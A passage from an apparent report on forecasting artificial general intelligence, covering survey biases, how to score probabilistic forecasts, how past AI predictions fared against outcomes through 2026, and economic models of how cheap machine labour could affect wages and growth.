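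People selected for their interest in AGI may also have thought harder about the question. Only 7.6% of the AI Impacts respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. A broad sample of AI researchers avoids much of the summit's bias, but most of the people in it study other subjects.

### The 85% who did not reply

Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) did not respond. One reader argued that people unworried about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so not many people quit when they saw questions about risk. It also notes that a more recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

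That exchange was mainly about the survey's estimates of danger. The measurable bias suggests that its arrival dates are slightly too late. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, but were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Highly cited researchers were also less likely to respond, at 69% of the average rate. These figures can't show what the majority who didn't respond think, but they make a large distortion in either direction seem less likely.

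Some critics suspect that AI Impacts shaped the survey to please its funders, which included Open Philanthropy. AI Impacts answers that money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. The data are also public, so anyone who distrusts the analysis can redo it, as Adamczewski did.

### Forced choices and rewards for accuracy

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has drawn a different complaint, that its first round, in 2025, gave members no way to predict less progress than its slow scenario described. Members had to say how well three scenarios for the end of 2030 would match reality, and could not answer "none of these". Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee. One critic thought this was already close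 to AGI.

A co-author of the study replied that the question asked which scenario matched best, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. The panel also answered many other questions, some of which allowed a wider range of outcomes. This defence is fair, but a reader who sees only the results could easily mistake the slow scenario for the least progress that experts expect.

The institute accepted a second criticism, that it had reported a forecast share as a probability. It had asked members what share of the panel would pick each scenario in 2030, and the average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. That share differs from a probability because someone who is 60% sure that the whole panel will pick the rapid scenario could reasonably answer either 60% or 100%. An update to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, records the institute's correction to its report.

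The institute uses the panel's later verdict so that it can reward accurate forecasts on questions with no official answer. AI Impacts pays people $50 whatever they predict, which encourages them to take part but not to be accurate. The 2026 AGI question also depends on a verdict, but it asks directly for a probability, which avoids the confusion. Its dates are still forecasts of when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after the technology arrives. A reward that nobody can collect for decades is also unlikely to make forecasts about 2050 more accurate.

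### Whether experts know more than laypeople

In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 dated predictions of human-level AI by experts and non-experts and found no clear difference between the two groups. Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. The predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open.

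These results suggest that experts were not drawing on any special knowledge of the date. They don't show who will prove more accurate, because most of the predictions could not yet be checked. The sample also included only people who had chosen to publish a prediction, and surveys of researchers don't always follow the same pattern. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date for tasks was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The 2023 figure was just inside the range that Armstrong and Sotala had found to be common.

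*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, so there is no way to tell how well calibrated the experts are. For a nearer milestone, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that AI experts have recently forecast more accurately than the other two groups, though they too underestimated the pace of progress.

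## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Nobody can grade a forecast of AGI yet, but forecasters have made many shorter-term predictions about AI, and the dates for some have passed. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress on tests of its ability and overestimated how much it would change driving and work.

### How to score a probability

An event can happen without proving wrong the person who gave it a 10% chance. To grade such forecasts, researchers usually use the Brier score:

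Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and anyone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school pupils. Three years earlier, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters' squared error is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955.

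| Probability given | Score, given that AI won gold | Score if it had not |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.955 | 0.0005 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both groups did far worse than chance. For comparison, superforecasters average 0.081 on the set of questions described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*.

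Under this formula, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance and forecasts 10% can expect a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. Rounding the forecast down to zero raises the expected score to 0.10, which is worse.

One terrible score proves little about a forecaster's skill. A forecaster who gives 2.3% to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one to happen. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many questions, and *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) attributes a good average score to calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

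### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and experts from June to October 2022. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first forecast alone, then superforecasters and experts debated in separate groups, and finally they joined mixed groups and forecast again. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

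Three of those questions asked how well language models would score on standard tests. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests the reading of long passages. The models scored higher than expected on all three.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
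| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no question gives an average Brier score of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four rows gives 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the four results were independent. But the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than four.

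The experts may also have been more hopeful about technology in general. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Over all 38 questions, the difference in accuracy between the groups was small and not statistically significant.

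Individual forecasters easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Such questions favor both rules, so the result doesn't prove that extending a trend is the best way to forecast AI, but it does suggest that forecasters should have a specific reason for departing from the trend.

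Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risks, including the risk from AI. High scores on those questions are therefore little reason to trust someone's long-range opinions, including on when AGI will arrive. The tournament's next test comes in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

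In another experiment, from 2021 to 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI benchmark scores with the actual scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that experts and superforecasters both greatly underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

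### Forecasts made in 2025

Respondents to the AI Digest survey, most of whom expected AGI soon, had a much better record on benchmarks. They forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their median answers with the outcomes.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
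| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents underestimated revenue by nearly half because they worked from old data and expected too little growth. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the year-end total for OpenAI and Anthropic was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting point, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

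The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Those who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results no more accurately than those who expected it later.

Forecasts from later in 2025 were often worse. Todd, who writes about AI and careers, joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel that August and graded his own answers in October 2026. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel gave answers lower than his 32%, although the AI Digest respondents had expected a higher score by the end of 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts in the panel's study gave AI an even chance of reaching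 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

Most people in Todd's comparison also expected METR's 80% time horizon to be three hours at the end of 2026, and AI reached that in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* was too fast on most measures but underestimated revenue. It forecast a yearly rate of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

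Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often set his forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends. The fast trend continued. He had also misread small gains on hard benchmarks. Early scores tend to grow by a constant factor, so a rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial on a chart but represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

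His median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### The surprise in mathematics

*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) notes that no AI system could earn a single point at the math olympiad in 2023. According to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), two Google DeepMind programs finished one point short of gold in 2024, although people first had to translate the problems into computer code and the programs ran for days.

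At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. Former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, while contest officials certified Google's result.

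Few people took AI's olympiad gold medals as a sign that it would soon solve famous open problems, because olympiad problems have known solutions and need only school mathematics. *The Mathematician's Assistant*, published a month after the olympiad, called the resolution of major conjectures "a distant prospect". AI Impacts had surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. Each of the seven problems on the list has carried a $1 million prize since 2000. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to by 2040.

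By May 2026, AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. One mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that he would have recommended the proof to a leading journal "without any hesitation", and bet that progress was not about to level off. In September, OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem by showing that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026).

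On 6 October, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts that each solved a well-known open problem. One proved a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Tim Santens, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), said he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction".

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, on 20 November. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A group of independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

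Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, calls the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis a huge surprise, even after everything else that had happened in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

The 2054 median was 28 years too late. Because a median is only the middle of a range, a fairer test is the probability the researchers gave to the first two years, which the survey's median alone doesn't show. If they gave the event the same chance each year until it happened, a median 29 years away implies about 2.4% a year, or just under 5% over two years. On the same assumption, the expert panel's 60% by 2040 implies about 6% a year. Both groups considered an early solution possible but improbable.

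Whether a forecast turns out to be right can also depend on how the question is worded. For example, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to be "operating independently" and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026, its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. Alpöge's proof might never count under these rules because he guided Claude.

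Mathematicians have compared the Riemann proof with the Go match of March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Many people in the field had thought such a win was still about ten years away. Commentators first took AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game for a mistake, and Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be the equivalent of that move for mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, points out that the two cases differ because Go players can keep competing with one another however strong the machines become, while a theorem needs proving only once.

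### Predictions that were too optimistic

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind AlphaGo, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better than they were within five years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in January 2025 that this hadn't happened and that the world needed more radiologists than ever. Radiologists do use the new tools, which help them see things they might otherwise miss. Brooks had heard similar predictions about doctors in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and IBM executives said a medical assistant might be available in as little as 18 months.

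Predictions about self-driving cars have missed more dates. Brooks collected predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017, and every one due by the end of 2024 had failed. By then, Elon Musk had promised self-driving Teslas "next year" for eleven years in a row. Some driverless taxis were carrying passengers, but Brooks argued that they weren't what the companies had promised, because remote staff gave the cars advice every mile or two. Paying those staff uses up some of the savings from not having a driver, which are much of the commercial case for driverless taxis.

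AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five. It marked the olympiad gold medal forecast as a hit and the other four as misses: Hinton's forecast, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025.

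An event may still be close when its predicted date passes. By November 2026, the newest models could finish software tasks that take a person about a week, so Altman's prediction was closer to the truth than Hinton's was five years after Hinton made it. Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months. Readers who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

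On 1 January 2018, Brooks also published his own dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Each has a label such as "no earlier than" or "by" a given year, and he never edits the original wording. Every January he marks which were accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic. In 2025 he added a category, "hemming and hawing", for events that seem to have happened early but depend on hidden human help.

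Because the wording of Brooks's predictions is fixed, they are much easier to check than those of most sceptics. The new category is reasonable for taxis with remote staff, but it also makes it easier for him to excuse a prediction that was too pessimistic. His broader claims have a mixed record. In the same scorecard he wrote that the world was not on the verge of replacing scientists with AI programs. AI has not replaced scientists, but someone who read that sentence in January 2025 would not have expected what AI would do in mathematics in 2026. He has since predicted that the hands of humanoid robots will remain far inferior to human hands beyond 2036.

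Forecasters were mostly too cautious about AI's abilities, as measured by benchmarks and proofs, but those who expected these abilities to quickly replace radiologists and taxi drivers were too hopeful. To replace these workers, a machine must also handle rare cases, satisfy regulators and customers, and cost less than the person. Revenue is an exception, because it depends on people paying for AI and still grew faster than almost anyone expected.

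### Wider ranges and later dates

The computer scientist Peter Denning wrote in *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, published in Communications of the ACM around 2012, that the most useful answer is often "I don't know". He cited Philip Tetlock's study of 27,450 predictions by 284 experts, which found the predictions no better than random guessing. He thought models work well for planets and assembly lines, which behave the same way every time, and badly where the outcome depends on what people decide.

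Planners who don't know when human-brain-equivalent computing will arrive still have to guess at dates when they sign a lease or order a ship. A wide range of dates expresses that uncertainty best. People often give a late date instead, reasoning that something so uncertain can't be close, and this leads to very different plans.

Suppose a forecaster's median estimate for a milestone is 20 years away, with about two-thirds of the probability between 10 and 40 years. The table compares this forecast with one that has a wider range, one that has a later median and one that has both. All four assume that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve.

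| Median | Two-thirds of the probability | Chance within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 10 to 40 years | 2.3% | 50% | 97.7% |
| 20 years | 5 to 80 years | 15.9% | 50% | 84.1% |
| 40 years | 20 to 80 years | 0.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 40 years | 10 to 160 years | 6.7% | 30.9% | 69.1% |

Widening the range makes an early arrival about seven times as likely and also makes a very late one more likely. Moving the median later without widening the range nearly rules out an early arrival, so the forecast becomes more confident about something the forecaster claimed not to know. Doing both still makes arrival within five years almost three times as likely as in the original forecast.

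Uncertainty alone can't justify a forecast of late arrival. A 2.3% chance is a strong claim and needs evidence just as a 50% chance does. Defenders of late dates sometimes reply that the burden of proof lies with anyone who predicts something extraordinary, which is a sensible rule for deciding what to believe outright but not for setting probabilities.

Evidence that past forecasts were consistently too early is a better reason to choose a later date. Denning gives several cases. In the 1960s, researchers at MIT predicted that shared "computer utilities", much like today's cloud services, would be common by the 1980s, and they were 30 years too early. Alan Kay correctly forecast that personal computers would revolutionise computing, but he was 20 years early. These cases, along with self-driving cars and Kurzweil's early date for brain-equivalent hardware, support adding years to forecasts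 of when most people will use a new technology. For test scores, benchmark results since 2021 support moving forecasts earlier, at least while the present trend lasts.

A planner may also have good reason to act as though AI will arrive late, for example because retraining staff too soon is expensive. That reason concerns the consequences of being wrong, so it belongs in the decision about how to act. A planner who also adjusts the probability because of it counts it twice.

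### Why lists of surprises mislead

Selective examples can make forecasters look wrong in either direction. AI seems always to arrive early if the examples are Go, the olympiad and the Riemann hypothesis, and never to arrive if they are radiologists and taxis. Both lists leave out forgotten forecasts. If well-calibrated forecasters give each of 100 events a 5% chance, about five will happen, and an account of only those five would make the forecasters look badly wrong.

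In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by clearthis and Caracoa, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025. No AI system solved one by then, so their Brier score was 0.0001.

Complete records show less extreme results. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. These figures don't measure calibration, because the predictions have no probabilities attached and an author could score higher by choosing safer ones. A larger study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes' *Study Finds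 Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026)). Forecasts could therefore be good on average but poor on AI.

Naming the test in advance avoids much of the problem of choosing tests after the results are known. Yudkowsky argues that sceptics could reasonably have asked whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that 20 years ago he and his colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He objects to people who now dismiss each success and name a harder test.

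Memories of what people used to say are selective, so the December 2024 survey is better evidence. It asked more than a thousand researchers a specific question before anyone knew the answer. But it was one question about one field, mathematics, which suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof.

### Practices that improve forecasts

The evidence is strongest for combining forecasts, which works because individual errors partly cancel out. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's answers was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that pooling helped both superforecasters and ordinary forecasters in earlier work.

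Combining forecasts doesn't cancel errors that all the forecasters share. If every superforecaster underestimates AI, their median will too. Even when combined, the tournament's forecasts didn't beat simple trend extrapolation. Accuracy also depends on whose forecasts are combined. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared AI forecasting programs with professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, which is practically a tie, while a team of all 274 programs scored 12.08 points below.

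If forecasters err in the same direction on many questions, an analyst can use those errors to adjust new probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this improved one set of Brier scores from 0.0999 to 0.0934. The method needs many settled questions of the same kind, which don't exist for AGI.

Some evidence supports revising forecasts often. Steinhardt's machine-learning researchers made better forecasts after seeing a year of results, and Todd's became more accurate once he had corrected his two mistakes. Opinions can also go out of date quickly. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but a year later he thought they were close. These cases come from people who chose to track their own accuracy, so they may show the benefit of paying attention as much as of revising.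 Frequent revision can also mean following the latest result too closely, and the AI Futures Project's dates moved later and then earlier again within about a year.

Researchers have less direct evidence that forecasts become more accurate when forecasters give ranges for inputs or test how much each input changes the result. The argument for both practices rests mostly on arithmetic. A sensitivity test might have shown that the rate of algorithmic progress in the biological anchors model needed closer study, but it couldn't have shown what the correct rate was.

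Ranges help most when the evidence points to two different answers. METR's time horizon would reach a working year in 37 months on the faster trend and 65 on the slower one. When a forecaster can't tell which trend will hold, giving both dates with a probability for each shows planners that the early date is a real possibility and which measurement to watch. Taking the midpoint, as Todd often did, gives 51 months, which matches neither trend.

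## What cheap brain-equivalent computing would do to wages and growth

A computer that matches the brain matters to a business only if an hour of its work costs less than an hour of a person's. For the hardware alone:

hourly cost = price of enough chips ÷ hours they last

Suppose a $30,000 chip does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and runs around the clock for four years, or about 35,000 hours. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and somebody has the right software, the machine's work costs $0.86 an hour. If it takes 10¹⁷, the same work requires 100 chips and costs $86 an hour.

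Average prices at the end of 2025 were lower. By Epoch AI's sales data, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic then cost about $11,000.

| Brain's requirement (FLOP/s) | Cost per hour at $30,000 per chip | Cost per hour at the average price, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | $0.86 | $0.32 |
| 10¹⁶ | $8.60 | $3.20 |
| 10¹⁷ | $86 | $32 |
| 10¹⁸ | $860 | $320 |

Against a worker who costs $30 an hour, the machine is about 94 times cheaper in the top row and slightly more expensive at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Other costs matter most where the machine and the worker cost about the same. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour and H100 efficiency, electricity adds $0.07 an hour at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and $7 at 10¹⁷. A machine that has work for only 40 hours a week costs 4.2 times as much per useful hour. A firm that buys now also misses next year's lower price. Chips that improve 1.49-fold a year lose value at a continuous rate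 of about 40%, so with interest at 5%, the first year of ownership costs 45% of the purchase price, instead of the 25% in the table.

Cheap hardware has not been enough so far to make machines a general substitute for human workers. Grace calculated that machines matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009, but no program could then do such a worker's job.

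The price of what AI can already do is therefore a better guide to the near future. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Between April 2024 and late 2025 that cost fell five- to tenfold a year, much faster than chip prices, although the programming data were too sparse to be sure of any decline. The cost of testing the latest models stayed flat or rose, because better models were larger and reasoned at greater length. A firm will therefore soon pay very little if last year's quality is enough, but its bill may never fall if it needs the best model.

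### Hanson's machine workers

Economists have asked what happens to everybody's wages once machines win this comparison. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, added machine workers to a standard growth model:

Y = A × Lᵅ × Kᵝ × Mᵞ, where L = H + U

Y is output, A is the level of technology, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. L is labour, the sum of human workers (H) and machines that can replace them (U). The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input.

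At first a machine worker costs more than a person, so nobody builds any. Computers help workers in this period, and wages rise along with output per person. Once the cost of a machine worker falls to the human wage, firms start building them, and competition ties the wage to the machine's cost from then on. If computer prices halve every two years, so do wages, and a wage of $30 an hour falls to 94 cents in ten years.

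Output grows much faster meanwhile, because the number of workers no longer depends on births. Hanson's formula for steady growth is

growth = (g + αn + γd) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

where g is the growth of technology, n the growth of the human population and d the rate at which computer prices fall. He took g as 1%, n as 1.5%, and α, β and γ as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. With prices halving every two years (d of about 35%), the economy grows 4.3% a year. When machines take over all labour, α drops to zero and γ rises to 0.27, and the economy grows 45% a year, doubling every 18 months. Epoch AI's two rates of chip improvement would give 41% and 51%.

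The result for wages changes completely if there is even a small amount of work that only people can do, such as serving customers who may pay for the status of having a human servant. If such work keeps α at 0.05, the economy still doubles every 27 months, and wages rise with it. But if α dropped suddenly from 0.25 to 0.05, wages would first fall to a fifth of their previous level and take over five years to recover at that growth rate.

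Hanson also tried letting technology improve with experience instead of at a fixed rate. Lowering α from 0.25 to 0.241 then cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model had no steady growth rate. Planners can't get a reliable number from a forecast this sensitive to small changes in α, and Hanson preferred fixed rates partly for this reason.

### Restrepo's price for human skill

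Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a milder conclusion about wages. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that computers can eventually do any kind of work for some finite amount of computing:

work done = human labour + (computing used ÷ computing needed per unit of work)

He divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Energy and logistics are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. As computing becomes abundant, machines come to do all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output settles at

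output = a × (computing + human work measured in computing)

A worker then earns *a* times the amount of computing needed to replicate the hardest thing they do. People doing supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less than this, because otherwise somebody would automate their work.

In Restrepo's model the wage has a ceiling but doesn't fall towards zero as it does in Hanson's, because the two economists make different assumptions about extra machines. Hanson assumes diminishing returns, so each new machine adds less than the one before, and firms keep building until a machine is worth no more than its falling price. Restrepo assumes that doubling both computing and labour doubles output, which keeps the value of a unit of computing above a fixed floor. He also takes the supply of computing as given. Under these assumptions, a chip that could do $30 of work an hour would rent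 for $0.32 only once factories had built enough for everyone who wanted one.

Restrepo proves that total wages can't end up below their level before AGI. If they did, a small group of workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce what they used to, and add more to output than they took away by leaving. In a competitive economy, someone would take advantage of that gain, so wages couldn't stay that low. Particular groups can still lose, because the proof only covers workers as a whole. It also fails if the zone has to compete with data centres for land or energy.

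Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt Restrepo's conclusion that workers would benefit. Their reply, *Discussion*, points out that scarce materials such as rare earths could break the assumption about doubling. The proof also compares full automation with none, but today's economy is already partly automated. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

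In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero because computing keeps growing while people's contribution stays fixed. The share can't exceed the fraction of total computing power, human and machine, that human brains supply. If a brain is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, eight billion people have about 530 times the computing power of the world's AI chips in January 2026. If the chips' total computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will match that of human brains in six and a half years, or in eleven and a half if a brain is equivalent to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Labour could then receive at most half of all income, and at most about 5% three years later. These dates assume that software is as efficient as the brain and that machines can do every bottleneck task.

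How the transition affects workers depends on what is holding automation back. If computing is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better methods, each breakthrough spreads at once. People whose tasks have not yet been automated can earn large wage premiums for a while, then lose them suddenly when software can do the last of those tasks.

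### Growth that feeds on itself

Using AI for science speeds up growth in Restrepo's model but never makes it explode:

growth of output = growth of computing × (1 + 1 ÷ β)

Here β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. If computing grows 10% a year and β is 2, output grows 15% a year. Growth stays at 15% because extra output doesn't make computing grow faster.

In models of explosive growth, it does. If machines do all the work, output is proportional to capital, and

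growth of capital = saving rate × output per unit of capital

If an economy saves 20% of its output and its capital produces half its own value each year, its capital grows 10% a year. Technology that doubles each machine's output raises this to 20%. If machines also do the research, a bigger economy improves its technology faster and so grows faster still. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, list work by Tom Davidson and by Epoch AI among the studies that highlight this possibility. All of this depends on machines taking over both production and research. If either still needs people, population growth eventually limits the feedback between economic growth and technology.

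In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs of such a take-off in American data. He defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year. In his model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between inputs. An elasticity of 2 means that if wages rise 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms use 2% more machines per worker. If the elasticity is above 1, fast-improving information technology takes a growing share of production and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, that share shrinks until further improvement hardly matters, because people also need food, energy and other things that aren't information.

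In one simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25 and assumed that capital improved by 10% a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were rising 200% a year, although labour's share of income was falling towards zero.

He then proposed six tests. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* includes three of them in a set of 12 indicators that it updates monthly.

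| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | Dropped as hard to measure |
| Faster productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Positive, singularity about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Negative | Dropped because it could go either way |
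| Rising share of information capital | Positive, singularity over 100 years away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Productivity gains that official statistics miss | Negative | Dropped as hard to measure |

The lab rated two of its indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found nothing decisive. The two strong indicators are weaker evidence than their rating suggests, because both continue trends that began long before current AI, and the lab counts the persistence of an old trend as evidence.

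The tests might not give much warning either. In Hanson's simplest model, income shares and growth stay constant until a machine worker costs less than a person, so Nordhaus's tests would show no sign of the change beforehand. They work better if automation spreads gradually, as it does in Nordhaus's own model and has in the past.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Workers' productivity has risen far less than that, and Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year over that period.

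Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti explain this with weak links. In their model, a machine can replace a worker completely within a task, but one task is a poor substitute for another:

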